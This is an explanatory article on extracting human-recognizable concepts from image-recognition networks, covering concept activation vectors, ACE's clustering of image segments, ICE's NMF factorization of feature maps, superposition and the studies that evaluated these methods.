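# Concept extraction from deep vision models with dictionary learning, from ACE and NMF to overcomplete dictionaries

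## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

Concept extraction identifies the visual patterns that a trained image-recognition network uses. Such a network turns a picture into long lists of numbers, its activations, before it produces an answer. Concept extraction searches those activations for directions that correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a wheel, fur or a shadow. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained machine learning models arrive at their outputs. Most of the work concerns convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, and ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and compare networks.

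The early methods needed a person to choose the concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) showed how to find the direction for a concept from a set of example pictures. ACE, introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), needs no such examples because it clusters pieces of images by their activations. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ICE, and *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) both use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which rebuilds activations by adding patterns together and never subtracting them. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that can learn more directions than a layer has neurons, came into use alongside these methods. According to *A Holistic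 Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues), all the automatic methods solve versions of dictionary learning, the older problem of finding a set of directions from which the activations can be rebuilt.

### A mistake that a heatmap leaves unexplained

A ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". Researchers usually investigate such errors with a heatmap, or saliency map, which scores each pixel by how strongly the output depends on it. In the simplest version, a pixel's score is the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. A heatmap of the astronaut photograph shows which part of the picture most influenced the answer, but not what pattern the network detected there or why it answered "shovel".

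Fel, Picard and colleagues ran CRAFT on the same photograph. They labeled the two concepts with the most influence on the output "dirt", which is common in ImageNet's pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they clear snow from a driveway. They suggest that the training data probably contained no astronaut's trousers and that the network matched them to a snow-shoveler's. This explanation is plausible, but it covers only one image. The researchers also chose the labels, because CRAFT returns only directions and example crops, which a person has to name.

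Heatmaps have also done poorly in a controlled test. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to establish whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered. People judged correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered only three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) draws a milder conclusion from tests with users: heatmaps are enough to expose a bias in simple settings but fail in complex ones. One of the two remedies the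 thesis explores is to identify what a network detects as well as where, which requires examining the network's internal activations.

### Activations, dictionaries and codes

Cut the network at one layer. The part before the cut, h, takes an image x and computes its activations. The part after the cut, g, takes the activations and computes the output, so the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)). (The CRAFT paper uses the same two letters the other way round.)

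A neuron is one coordinate of the layer's activations, and p is the number of neurons. In a convolutional network, a neuron is one channel, the output of one filter, which has a value at every position of a coarse grid over the image. CRAFT averages each channel over the grid, so every crop of an image yields p numbers. ICE instead treats each grid position as a small patch with its own p numbers.

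The activations of p neurons define a point in a space with p axes, one for each neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed ratio among the activations, for instance twice as much activation in neuron 1 as in neuron 2. The neuron axes are p of the infinitely many directions in the space.

Now collect the activations of n images, crops or patches in a matrix A, one row for each. Concept extraction looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

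A ≈ ZDᵀ

| Symbol | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | n × p | activation matrix: one row per image, crop or patch, one column per neuron |
| D | p × k | dictionary: k directions in activation space, one per column |
| Z | n × k | code: how much of each direction every row of A contains |

Each column of D is a dictionary element (also called an atom) and a candidate concept. Row i of A is approximately a weighted sum of the elements, Zᵢ₁d₁ + Zᵢ₂d₂ + … + Zᵢₖdₖ.

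Suppose a layer has three neurons and the dictionary has two elements, "wheel" = (2, 1, 0) and "fur" = (0, 1, 3). A picture of a dog beside a bicycle gives the activations (4, 3, 3), which equal two times "wheel" plus one times "fur", so the picture's code is (2, 1). A picture of the dog alone might have the code (0, 1). A code is sparse when most of its entries are zero. One would hope for sparse codes if the elements are real visual patterns, because any one photograph contains few of the things a network can detect.

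Concept extraction methods fit Z and D by minimizing ‖A − ZDᵀ‖²_F, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of its reconstruction. This problem has many solutions, because replacing Z by ZM and Dᵀ by M⁻¹Dᵀ, for any invertible k × k matrix M, leaves the product unchanged but turns the concepts in the dictionary into mixtures of the original ones. Each method therefore adds constraints to select among the solutions, and according to Fel, Boutin and colleagues, the methods differ in exactly these constraints. The clustering in ACE gives every row of Z a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each image piece contains exactly one concept. NMF forbids negative entries in both Z and D, which suits layers that end in a ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative values with zero. A sparse autoencoder computes Z with a small network and limits the number of nonzero entries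 in Z. The concepts a method finds therefore depend on its constraints as well as on the vision model it analyzes.

### Directions from labeled examples

A person who already has a concept in mind can find its direction without factoring anything. To find the direction for stripes, Kim and colleagues collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, pass both through h, and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the activation space in two. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to this hyperplane and points to the side where the striped examples lie. The derivative of a class score along the CAV measures how sensitive the class is to the concept. Kim and colleagues base their TCAV score on this derivative.

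For the class "dumbbell", just 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to identify "arms" as the concept that mattered most, which agrees with earlier visualizations in which dumbbells came with an arm attached. Sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV provided another check. Among images of stripes, pinstripes ranked as most similar to the CAV for "CEO", and among pictures of neckties, women wearing them ranked as most similar to the CAV for "model women". The vectors evidently pick up something of the intended concept, along with whatever else its example pictures have in common.

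The procedure always returns a vector, even when the images share no concept, because a classifier trained on two random sets of photographs still has a boundary and a direction perpendicular to it. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and reject concepts whose scores are not consistent across runs. CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are also not independent of one another, since they are far from perpendicular.

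Later papers also use the term CAV for the columns of D. A classifier's CAV is the direction that best separates examples of a concept from non-examples, whereas a column of D is a direction that helps reconstruct activations. The two directions may differ even for the same concept.

The larger difficulty with labeled examples is that somebody has to think of the concept first. Ghorbani and colleagues argued for automatic extraction because there is no limit to the concepts one might test, people may fail to pick the right ones, and a method that only tests concepts people supply can discover little. For the astronaut photograph, an investigator might well have collected pictures of shovels, gloves or helmets, but probably not of ski pants. Automatic methods find directions first, and people name them afterwards. This removes the need to label examples, but some directions may have no good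 name.

### Why the neuron axes are not enough

The simplest dictionary D is the identity matrix, which needs no learning. Each neuron is then its own concept, and the activations are the code. This is a reasonable first guess because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special among all the directions in the space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis and point out that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an older ImageNet network, each match a single recognizable pattern, such as a curve.

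Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which share no known feature. The neuron's activation alone therefore doesn't show that an image contains a cat.

A layer can represent concepts distinctly even when its neurons are polysemantic. In the three-neuron example above, neuron 2 responds to both wheels and fur, yet "wheel" and "fur" are distinct directions. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, describes a similar case with neurons that are either on or off. Neurons A and B together stand for green, and D and E together stand for square. Each neuron helps represent several colors or several shapes, so only the combination of active neurons identifies a particular one.

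One possible explanation for this arrangement is that training produces patterns that lie at an angle to the neuron axes. If there are no more patterns than neurons, a suitable change of coordinates would then separate them all. The stronger superposition hypothesis is that a layer represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Some neurons must then be polysemantic, because there are more patterns than axes.

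A layer can represent more patterns than it has dimensions. A space with p dimensions has room for only p mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with p. Patterns whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so when one is present, the others appear to be faintly present too. This interference seldom matters if each pattern is rare.

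Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks. They trained a model to compress five synthetic features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

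Rarity matters because two features in opposite directions cancel if both occur at once. When only one occurs, the other reads as negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. In a regular pentagon with arms of length 1, an active feature has a projection of cos 144° ≈ −0.81 on the two far arms, which the ReLU also sets to zero. Its projection on the two neighboring arms is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and this interference remains unless the model filters it out by some other means.

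So superposition can happen in a trained network, but this doesn't establish that it accounts for polysemantic neurons in large vision models. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalize from their toy models to real networks. Evidence from larger models mostly concerns the weaker claim that concepts combine by addition. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) passed a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball through a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The two sets of activations added up to something close to the activations for a picture of both. The same held for real photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

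This is good support for treating concepts as directions, although the sample is small. It does not show that there are more concepts than neurons, because a layer with one clean neuron per concept would pass the same test. Klindt and colleagues accordingly call superposition a "key hypothesis".

The polysemantic neurons already observed are reason enough to try directions other than the neuron axes, even if the superposition hypothesis is false. Superposition would change only how many directions there are to find.

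### Undercomplete and overcomplete dictionaries

A dictionary is undercomplete if it has fewer elements than the layer has neurons (k < p) and overcomplete if it has more (k > p). An undercomplete dictionary can rebuild only activations that lie in a space of at most k dimensions, but if its elements are linearly independent, each activation has a unique best code. An overcomplete dictionary can span the whole space, but then infinitely many codes rebuild the same activation exactly. The usual way to choose between them is to take the sparsest. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that under suitable conditions this choice recovers the original components even when they outnumber the measurements. Klindt and colleagues use this result to argue that a sparse code could separate concepts that are in superposition if they rarely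 occur together.

ACE, ICE and CRAFT learn a small dictionary for each class, although they are often discussed together with superposition. For ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues start from 25 clusters per class and discard some, in a layer with more than a thousand channels. For ICE, Zhang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 concepts per class and used 10 in their study with human participants. Their main network was a ResNet50, whose last convolutional block has 2,048 channels. Fel, Picard and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their CRAFT experiments. A dictionary of 25 directions for 2,048 channels is undercomplete by a factor of about 80.

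This is consistent with the superposition hypothesis. Pictures of a single class contain only a fraction of the patterns a network can detect, so a few directions may describe them well even if the layer as a whole represents many more patterns. NMF's directions also need not be perpendicular, unlike those of principal component analysis, a standard factorization. But a dictionary with 25 elements cannot show whether a layer represents more patterns than it has neurons.

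The dictionaries become overcomplete only when they are combined across classes. Fel, Boutin and colleagues note that the combined dictionaries of all classes have more elements than the layer has neurons. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 10 concepts per class give 10,000 directions and 25 give 25,000, about five and twelve times the 2,048 channels. These totals overstate the number of distinct concepts. Each class is fitted separately, so grass behind a golf ball and grass under a spaniel can appear as two nearly parallel directions, and no step merges them. The combined dictionary also lacks a joint code that would describe an image using elements from several classes at once. Getting one requires training a single overcomplete dictionary on images of every class together, as is common with sparse autoencoders.

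## How ACE groups image segments into concepts

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) takes a trained network and a set of photographs of one class. It returns groups of image segments, each representing a candidate concept, and a score for how much each concept affects the network's prediction.

### Three aims for a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues thought "concept" was hard to define precisely, so they set three aims for concepts instead. An example of a concept should be meaningful on its own, like a patch of striped fur but unlike a single pixel, and different people should see the same meaning in it (meaningfulness). Examples of one concept should look alike and differ from examples of other concepts (coherency). The concept should be necessary for the network to predict the class correctly (importance).

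People judge whether a concept is meaningful and coherent, but its importance depends on how much the network relies on it. A pattern that people cannot name can therefore still be important to the network.

A person could produce meaningful and coherent concepts by cutting the interesting pieces out of every image and sorting them into groups. ACE automates both steps. It cuts up the images with a segmentation algorithm and uses the distance between two segments' activations in place of a person's judgment of how similar they look.

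### From photographs to ranked clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, for 100 randomly chosen classes. The procedure for one class is as follows.

1. Choose 50 training images of the class at random.
2. Cut each image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent pixels with similar colors, using a fast algorithm called SLIC. Do this three times, for 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures.
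3. Surround each segment with gray and resize it to the network's input size, ignoring its original proportions.
4. Pass every segment through the network and record its activations at "mixed_8", a late layer.
5. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, which alternately assigns each point to the nearest cluster center and moves each center to the mean of its points.
6. Keep the 40 segments closest to each center, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few images.
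7. Rank the remaining clusters by TCAV score, the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly toward the concept.

The three segmentations yield about 145 segments per image and 7,250 per class. At most 1,000 of these remain after step 6. ACE keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images, if it has more than 50 segments and they come from more than a quarter of the images, or if it has more than 100 segments. These counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, because a trimmed cluster has only 40 segments. The filter is meant to remove clusters that form by accident. For example, a lawn in one photograph of a police van can produce many similar pieces of grass that form their own cluster, although grass has little to do with police vans.

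SLIC's segments are sometimes meaningless or contain parts of several objects. Neural networks that segment images by meaning would produce cleaner segments, but they are slower and most cannot work at several resolutions. Early layers of Inception-V3 are better at matching colors and textures, later layers are better at matching objects, and the layer "mixed_8" gave the best balance. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried other clustering algorithms, one of which typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, but k-means with 25 clusters worked best.

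ACE uses the cluster centers only for grouping. To score a concept, it computes a CAV by comparing the concept's segments with random images. Kim and colleagues compute CAVs the same way, but with hand-picked examples instead of segments.

### What people recognized in the clusters

Two studies with 30 participants each tested coherency and meaningfulness. In the first, participants saw six image segments and had to find the one that did not belong. They answered 99% of the questions correctly for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts from Broden, a hand-labeled dataset. These scores show that ACE's clusters are coherent, but both are too close to perfect to establish which set of concepts is better.

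In the second study, participants saw four segments from one ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the ACE concept 95.6% of the time. This result partly measures coherency again, because four similar pictures look more meaningful than four unrelated ones. Participants then described their choice in one word, which is a harder test. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words accounted for 77% of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". They probably recognized the same thing but named it at different levels of detail. Still, when an ACE concept has a single label, another person would often have chosen a different one.

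Each study used only 15 ACE concepts, all from ImageNet, whose classes are mostly familiar objects. Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, applied ACE to microscope images of skin cancer and found some of the explanations unintuitive. Without training in pathology, a cluster of stained cells is much harder to interpret than a familiar object such as a wheel.

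### Removing, adding and stitching concepts

To test the concepts' importance, Ghorbani and colleagues segmented 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then either removed concepts from the images or added them, one at a time, in descending order of TCAV score. The top five concepts were enough to reach roughly 80% of the original accuracy. Removing these five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

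"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" also removes and adds concepts in random order and in reverse order. This comparison checks whether the ranking is informative, but it does not control for area. Removing a concept that covers much of the image will reduce accuracy more, whatever the concept shows.

A third test asked whether a class's concepts are enough without their usual arrangement. The researchers placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image and made 100 such images per class. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, the network classified more than 80% of the stitched images correctly. For more than half of the classes, it classified over 40% correctly. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. (The paper prints 0.001%, apparently the fraction 0.001 with a percent sign.)

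These rates are far above chance, which is consistent with earlier evidence that ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture and local detail. The rates vary widely between classes. Stripes seem to be enough for the network to recognize a zebra wherever they appear, but other classes evidently depend on how the parts are arranged or on patterns outside the top four.

### Basketball jerseys and other shortcuts

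For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them, so jerseys are a reliable sign of basketball in ImageNet. Stitched images of jerseys were enough for the network to predict "basketball". Such a network would probably do worse on a photograph of a ball lying in a driveway.

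Many of the other rankings match common sense. For police vans, the word "Police" mattered but the asphalt beneath them did not. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

Researchers have since mostly used ACE to find shortcuts of this kind. In *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024) retrained Inception-V3 on photographs of healthy and diseased leaves and reached a test accuracy of 95%. Many of the top concepts were disease spots or leaf veins, but others were background colors and leaf shadows. In the classes that the network recognized worst, the top concepts were mostly background. Amara and colleagues suggest that the backgrounds contributed to the errors. This is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining on more varied backgrounds.

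Sauter and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves, so they could check ACE's results. They put a small red square in the corner of every image of cancerous tissue and trained a network that then classified the test images perfectly. ACE returned the red square as a concept with the maximum score. In a second experiment, all the melanoma images came from one collection, and all the other images came from a different collection with different staining. ACE returned a single significant concept, whose segments all came from the same collection. This was hard to see by eye, and the researchers confirmed it by listing the segments' origins. Two other planted faults, a missing tissue type and a shortage of tumor samples, produced charts too similar to tell the faults apart.

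Sauter and colleagues did not test ACE on shortcuts that depend on position, such as a label determined by whatever lies at the center of an image. A heatmap is better for finding these shortcuts, because ACE displays segments without their surroundings and a user cannot see where in the image they were.

### Cut-out segments as unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on whole photographs has rarely been given an enlarged image segment on a gray background, so its activations may reflect the gray, the segment's outline or the change in size as much as the content. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged that their similarity measure works best with networks that are robust to changes in scale and aspect ratio.

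Sauter and colleagues report that the skin-cancer networks associated the outline of a padded superpixel with a particular class, so the concepts looked random and some TCAV scores favored the wrong class. The problem disappeared when they trained the networks to ignore gray areas by covering random parts of the training images with gray. This fix has to be applied during training, so it doesn't help explain a finished model.

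In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) tested ACE on industrial inspection, where size matters because a small hole may be normal and a large one a defect. One network classified photographs of concrete as cracked or sound with 99.9% accuracy. The photographs contain no other notable features, so cracks should be the most important concept. In three example runs, only about 20% of ACE's concepts contained cracks, and most of those scored close to 0, which would mean that a crack counted against the answer "cracked". No concept scored above 0.61. On photographs of metal nuts, ACE at its best setting produced ten concepts on average, half of them relevant to the defect.

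Posada-Moreno and colleagues attribute the low scores to the segmentation, the padding and the resizing. SLIC cuts along edges, and a crack is an edge, so the segmentation removes the context that makes the crack recognizable. They also criticize the TCAV score for comparing padded concept segments with random images that are whole photographs, because a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart by the padding alone.

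Their alternative, SPACE, cuts each image into squares and keeps the 10% that a heatmap marks as most important. It then tiles each square to fill the frame without resizing it, and builds the random comparison images in the same way. In both example runs on concrete, SPACE returned a single concept, cracks, with a score of 1.0. Because the right answer was known, this is strong evidence that ACE's preprocessing can spoil its scores. The evidence that SPACE is the better method in general is weaker, because the researchers chose datasets in which scale matters and judged the relevance of the concepts themselves. SPACE also cannot find a pattern that its heatmap misses.

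ACE's clustering can also fail on images very unlike ImageNet's. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) reports trials of ACE on networks trained on CIFAR (tiny photographs) and QuickDraw (sketches). ACE put background and arbitrary parts of objects in the same cluster, and its concepts showed almost no consistency. The paper's explanation is that distances between activations match human judgments of similarity only in networks trained on something like ImageNet. This condition may be too strict, since Sauter and colleagues obtained usable clusters from networks trained only on tissue images.

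Cutting segments out is still useful because the activations at one position in a convolutional network depend on a wide area of the image, so those for a wheel also contain information about the car and the road. For this reason, *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) still blanks out the surroundings and enlarges the segment, although it finds segments by clustering the network's own activations, which ties them to what the network distinguishes.

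Other fixes change the segments or drop them. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) clusters activation vectors and represents each concept by several directions instead of one. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) introduced its successor, HU-MCD, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. HU-MCD goes back to segments but takes them from Segment Anything, a large neural network that outlines objects far better than superpixels do. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders instead, the drawback is that HU-MCD finds coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" and struggles with textures, colors and subtypes.

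### Choosing the layer and the number of clusters

The user has to choose which layer's activations ACE uses, and no single choice suits every network. When Sauter and colleagues applied ACE to skin-cancer networks using activations from the convolutional layers, it grouped segments by their position in the frame. They obtained meaningful concepts only from the fully connected layers near the output, where every neuron receives input from the whole image.

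ACE splits one concept into several if it uses too many clusters, and mixes different concepts if it uses too few. Ghorbani and colleagues found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high scores. They could not tell whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether the clusters should be merged. They also found some incoherent clusters, though never among the five most important concepts of a class.

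Running ACE class by class produces further duplicates, so *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) clusters the extracted concepts. This second clustering shows, for instance, that white wolves and Samoyeds, a breed of white dog, share a "white fur" concept, which may help explain why a network confuses them. Huang and colleagues also describe ConceptExtract, a tool in which a person corrects the segments that ACE proposes. This brings back some of the manual work that ACE was meant to remove.

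### What the clusters leave out

Each segment belongs to exactly one cluster, even if it shows two things. With "wheel" = (2, 1, 0) and "fur" = (0, 1, 3) from the earlier example, the activations (4, 3, 3) contain two parts wheel and one part fur. If these two directions are the cluster centers, the squared distance is 17 to "wheel" and 20 to "fur", so k-means assigns the segment to "wheel". The code changes from (2, 1) to (1, 0), which loses both the fur and the strength of the wheel. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) lists this loss of information among ACE's flaws.

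ACE also loses information by discarding segments, at least 86% of them under the original settings. Many of these are near-copies of segments it keeps. But the filters are designed to drop patterns that are rare in a class, and such patterns can still determine individual predictions.

High TCAV scores do not guarantee that the surviving concepts explain the network's answers. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) call a set of concepts complete if one can recover the network's predictions from the concepts alone. To score completeness, they subtract the accuracy of guessing from both the best accuracy attainable with the concepts and the network's original accuracy, then divide the first result by the second. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two patterns is present, and each pattern appears independently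 in half of the images. Knowing one pattern gives 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, so its completeness is 0. Both patterns together have a completeness of 1. TCAV scores might miss both patterns, because adding either one raises the output in some images and lowers it in others.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether ACE recovers concepts known in advance. They generated images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, of which only five determined the labels. Twenty participants looked at the image patches closest to each extracted concept and named the shape they had in common. With ACE, they identified 2.75 of the five relevant shapes on average, or 3.0 when square patches replaced the superpixels. They identified 3.75 with plain k-means on patch activations, 3.875 with principal component analysis, and all five with the researchers' own method, which optimizes completeness directly.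 ACE's extra steps did not improve on simple clustering in this test, though only eight people saw each method's results, and colored shapes on a plain background differ greatly from photographs.

*FACE* (2025) compares ACE with several NMF-based methods, using a ResNet-34 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ACE scored substantially lower in tests that insert or delete concepts and record the effect on the prediction. *FACE* proposes a competing method, but its comparison agrees with the results on synthetic shapes.

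ACE's concepts also cannot be used to reconstruct a prediction. The network processed each segment separately, on a gray background and at a different size, so adding up the clusters of a picture's segments does not recover the activations of the whole picture. Without reconstructed activations to pass through g, the rest of the network, there is no way to measure fidelity. The TCAV scores do not divide up an individual prediction either, since each is a share of images and is computed separately for its concept. ACE can show that jerseys matter for "basketball" in general, but not how much of the score for one photograph came from the jerseys and how much from the ball. Zhang and colleagues designed ICE to be invertible for this reason.

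## How ICE factors feature maps with NMF, k-means or PCA

ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) keeps ACE's general plan but factors the activations of whole images instead of clustering cut-out segments, so one patch of an image can contain several concepts in different amounts. ICE can also rebuild the activations from the concepts and pass them through the rest of the network. Comparing the resulting prediction with the original shows how much information the concepts have lost.

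ICE works with any factorization that has an approximate inverse. Zhang and colleagues tried k-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and NMF, and recommended NMF.

### How NMF finds its concepts

NMF looks for the Z and D that minimize

‖A − ZDᵀ‖²_F, with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0,

where "≥ 0" means that no entry is negative. The user chooses the number of concepts, k, in advance. Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, point out that this error is convex in Z alone and in D alone, but not in both together. A convex function has no local minimum that is worse than its global minimum, so each half of the problem is easy to solve even though the whole is hard.

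The usual approach alternates between solving for Z and solving for D. With D fixed, non-negative least squares finds, for each row of A, the non-negative combination of dictionary elements closest to that row. With Z fixed, the same method solves for D one neuron at a time. Neither step can increase the error, so the error eventually settles. It may settle at a local minimum, however, and different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

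Lee and Seung use a shortcut that improves each half without solving it completely. In the notation used here, their two update rules are

Z ← Z ∘ (AD) / (ZDᵀD)

D ← D ∘ (AᵀZ) / (DZᵀZ)

where ∘ and / multiply and divide entry by entry. They proved that neither update ever increases the error. The ratios are never negative, so entries that start out positive cannot change sign, and every ratio equals 1 once the reconstruction is perfect.

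NMF allows no negative entries, so its elements cannot cancel each other out. In PCA, an element can include something that is absent from an image, because another element can subtract it. In NMF the unwanted part would remain as an error, which pushes the elements toward groups of neurons that are active together. The constraint also suits activations that have passed through a ReLU, which are never negative, and concepts such as fur, since a negative amount of fur has no obvious meaning.

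Lee and Seung had shown that this constraint can separate a whole into parts. On 2,429 small pictures of faces, NMF with 49 elements learned parts such as mouths and noses. PCA learned distorted whole faces that partly cancel each other, and a form of clustering learned typical whole faces. They cautioned that NMF might not find parts in pictures of objects from very different viewpoints. Applying NMF to network activations reduces part of this problem. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so wheels on the left and right of a photograph produce similar rows of A. A wheel seen from the front may still produce a different row from one seen from the side.

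### Fur and grass under three factorizations

To see how the three methods differ, suppose a layer has three neurons, fur produces the activations (2, 1, 0), and grass produces (0, 1, 2). One image contains only fur, another only grass, and a third both, with activations (2, 2, 2). Each method may use two dictionary elements.

| Image | Activations | NMF code | k-means code | PCA code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
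| Fur | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1/3) |
| Grass | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1/3) |
| Both | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2/3) |

NMF recovers fur and grass as its two elements and rebuilds all three images exactly. No other non-negative dictionary of two elements can do this, apart from reordered or rescaled versions of the same one. Each element of an exact dictionary must be a combination x · fur + y · grass = (2x, x + y, 2y), and a negative x or y would make neuron 1 or neuron 3 negative. Each element is therefore a non-negative mix of fur and grass, and only fur and grass themselves can rebuild the two images that contain a single pattern.

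This result depends on the zeros in the example. If fur were (2, 1, 1) and grass (1, 1, 2), NMF could return (3, 1, 0) in place of fur, because half of (3, 1, 0) plus half of grass gives fur. The vector (3, 1, 0) is twice fur minus grass, so non-negativity alone does not always prevent mixtures.

If the original fur and grass stay fixed and the code of the third image starts at (0.5, 2), the first update gives (0.67, 1.14), the second (0.89, 1.07) and the third (0.97, 1.03). The updates converge to (1, 1).

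A patch with activations (4, 1, 0) activates neuron 1 more strongly than fur alone would explain. Ordinary least squares would describe it as 1.83 times fur minus 0.17 times grass, and the reconstruction would have an activation of −0.33 at neuron 3, which a ReLU cannot produce. NMF sets the grass coefficient to zero and uses 1.8 times fur, which gives a slightly larger error.

K-means must assign the mixed image to a single cluster, as in the earlier wheel example, and fur and grass are equally good choices. If the image joins fur, the cluster's center is (2, 1.5, 1), which matches neither fur nor the mixture. A third cluster would fix the reconstruction, but it would make "fur with grass" a separate concept. K-means can also split one concept by strength, because faint fur and intense fur lie far apart even though they point in the same direction. NMF would represent both with different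 amounts of the same element.

PCA first subtracts the average activation and then finds the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most. Its first direction is proportional to (1, 0, −1), which is fur minus grass, and its second is proportional to (1, 1, 1), which is fur plus grass. Without the subtraction, the same two directions come out in the opposite order. PCA rebuilds all three images exactly, but neither direction is fur or grass alone. The image with both patterns has a code of 0 on the first direction, even though that direction is made from those two patterns.

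### From a feature map to a rebuilt prediction

Before ICE, Olah and colleagues (2018) applied NMF to the activations of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They flattened the activations into a table of grid positions and channels, then used NMF to reduce hundreds of channels to a few groups. In their experience, these groups represented the activations less efficiently than groups found without the non-negativity constraint, but seemed more independent and more meaningful. They did not test this with users. They factored each image separately and thought that reusing one image's groups on another would not be effective, so their groups could explain a single image but could not show what a whole class has in common.

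ICE fits one dictionary to many images of a class. For a ResNet50 it works as follows.

1. Pass photographs of the class through the network up to its last convolutional block. At the usual image size, each photograph gives a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels.
2. Flatten the grids so that every position becomes a row of A. A hundred photographs give 4,900 rows.
3. Factor A into ZDᵀ.
4. For a new photograph, keep D fixed and compute only the codes of its 49 positions.
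5. Multiply these codes by Dᵀ, arrange the result as a grid again, and pass it through the rest of the network, g.

To display a concept, ICE averages its code over each image's grid and picks the images with the highest averages. The codes at the individual positions form a heatmap, which ICE rescales to between 0 and 1 before highlighting the regions above 0.5. Users can see where in a photograph the concept appears, which ACE's isolated segments do not show. The outlines are coarse because each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels and its activations also depend on the surrounding pixels.

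Zhang and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because g is then very simple. In a ResNet50, g averages each channel over the grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Both operations are linear, so they can be applied separately to the concepts and to the residual U = A − ZDᵀ, the part of the activations that the concepts fail to reproduce:

class score = z̄Dᵀw + ūw + b

Here z̄ and ū are the averages of the image's codes and residuals over its grid, w contains the class's weights for the channels, and b is a constant. The first term is the sum of the concepts' contributions, and the second is the part of the score that the explanation leaves out. At an earlier layer, g is not linear, so the score does not split this way, though ICE can still compare the prediction from the rebuilt feature map with the original prediction.

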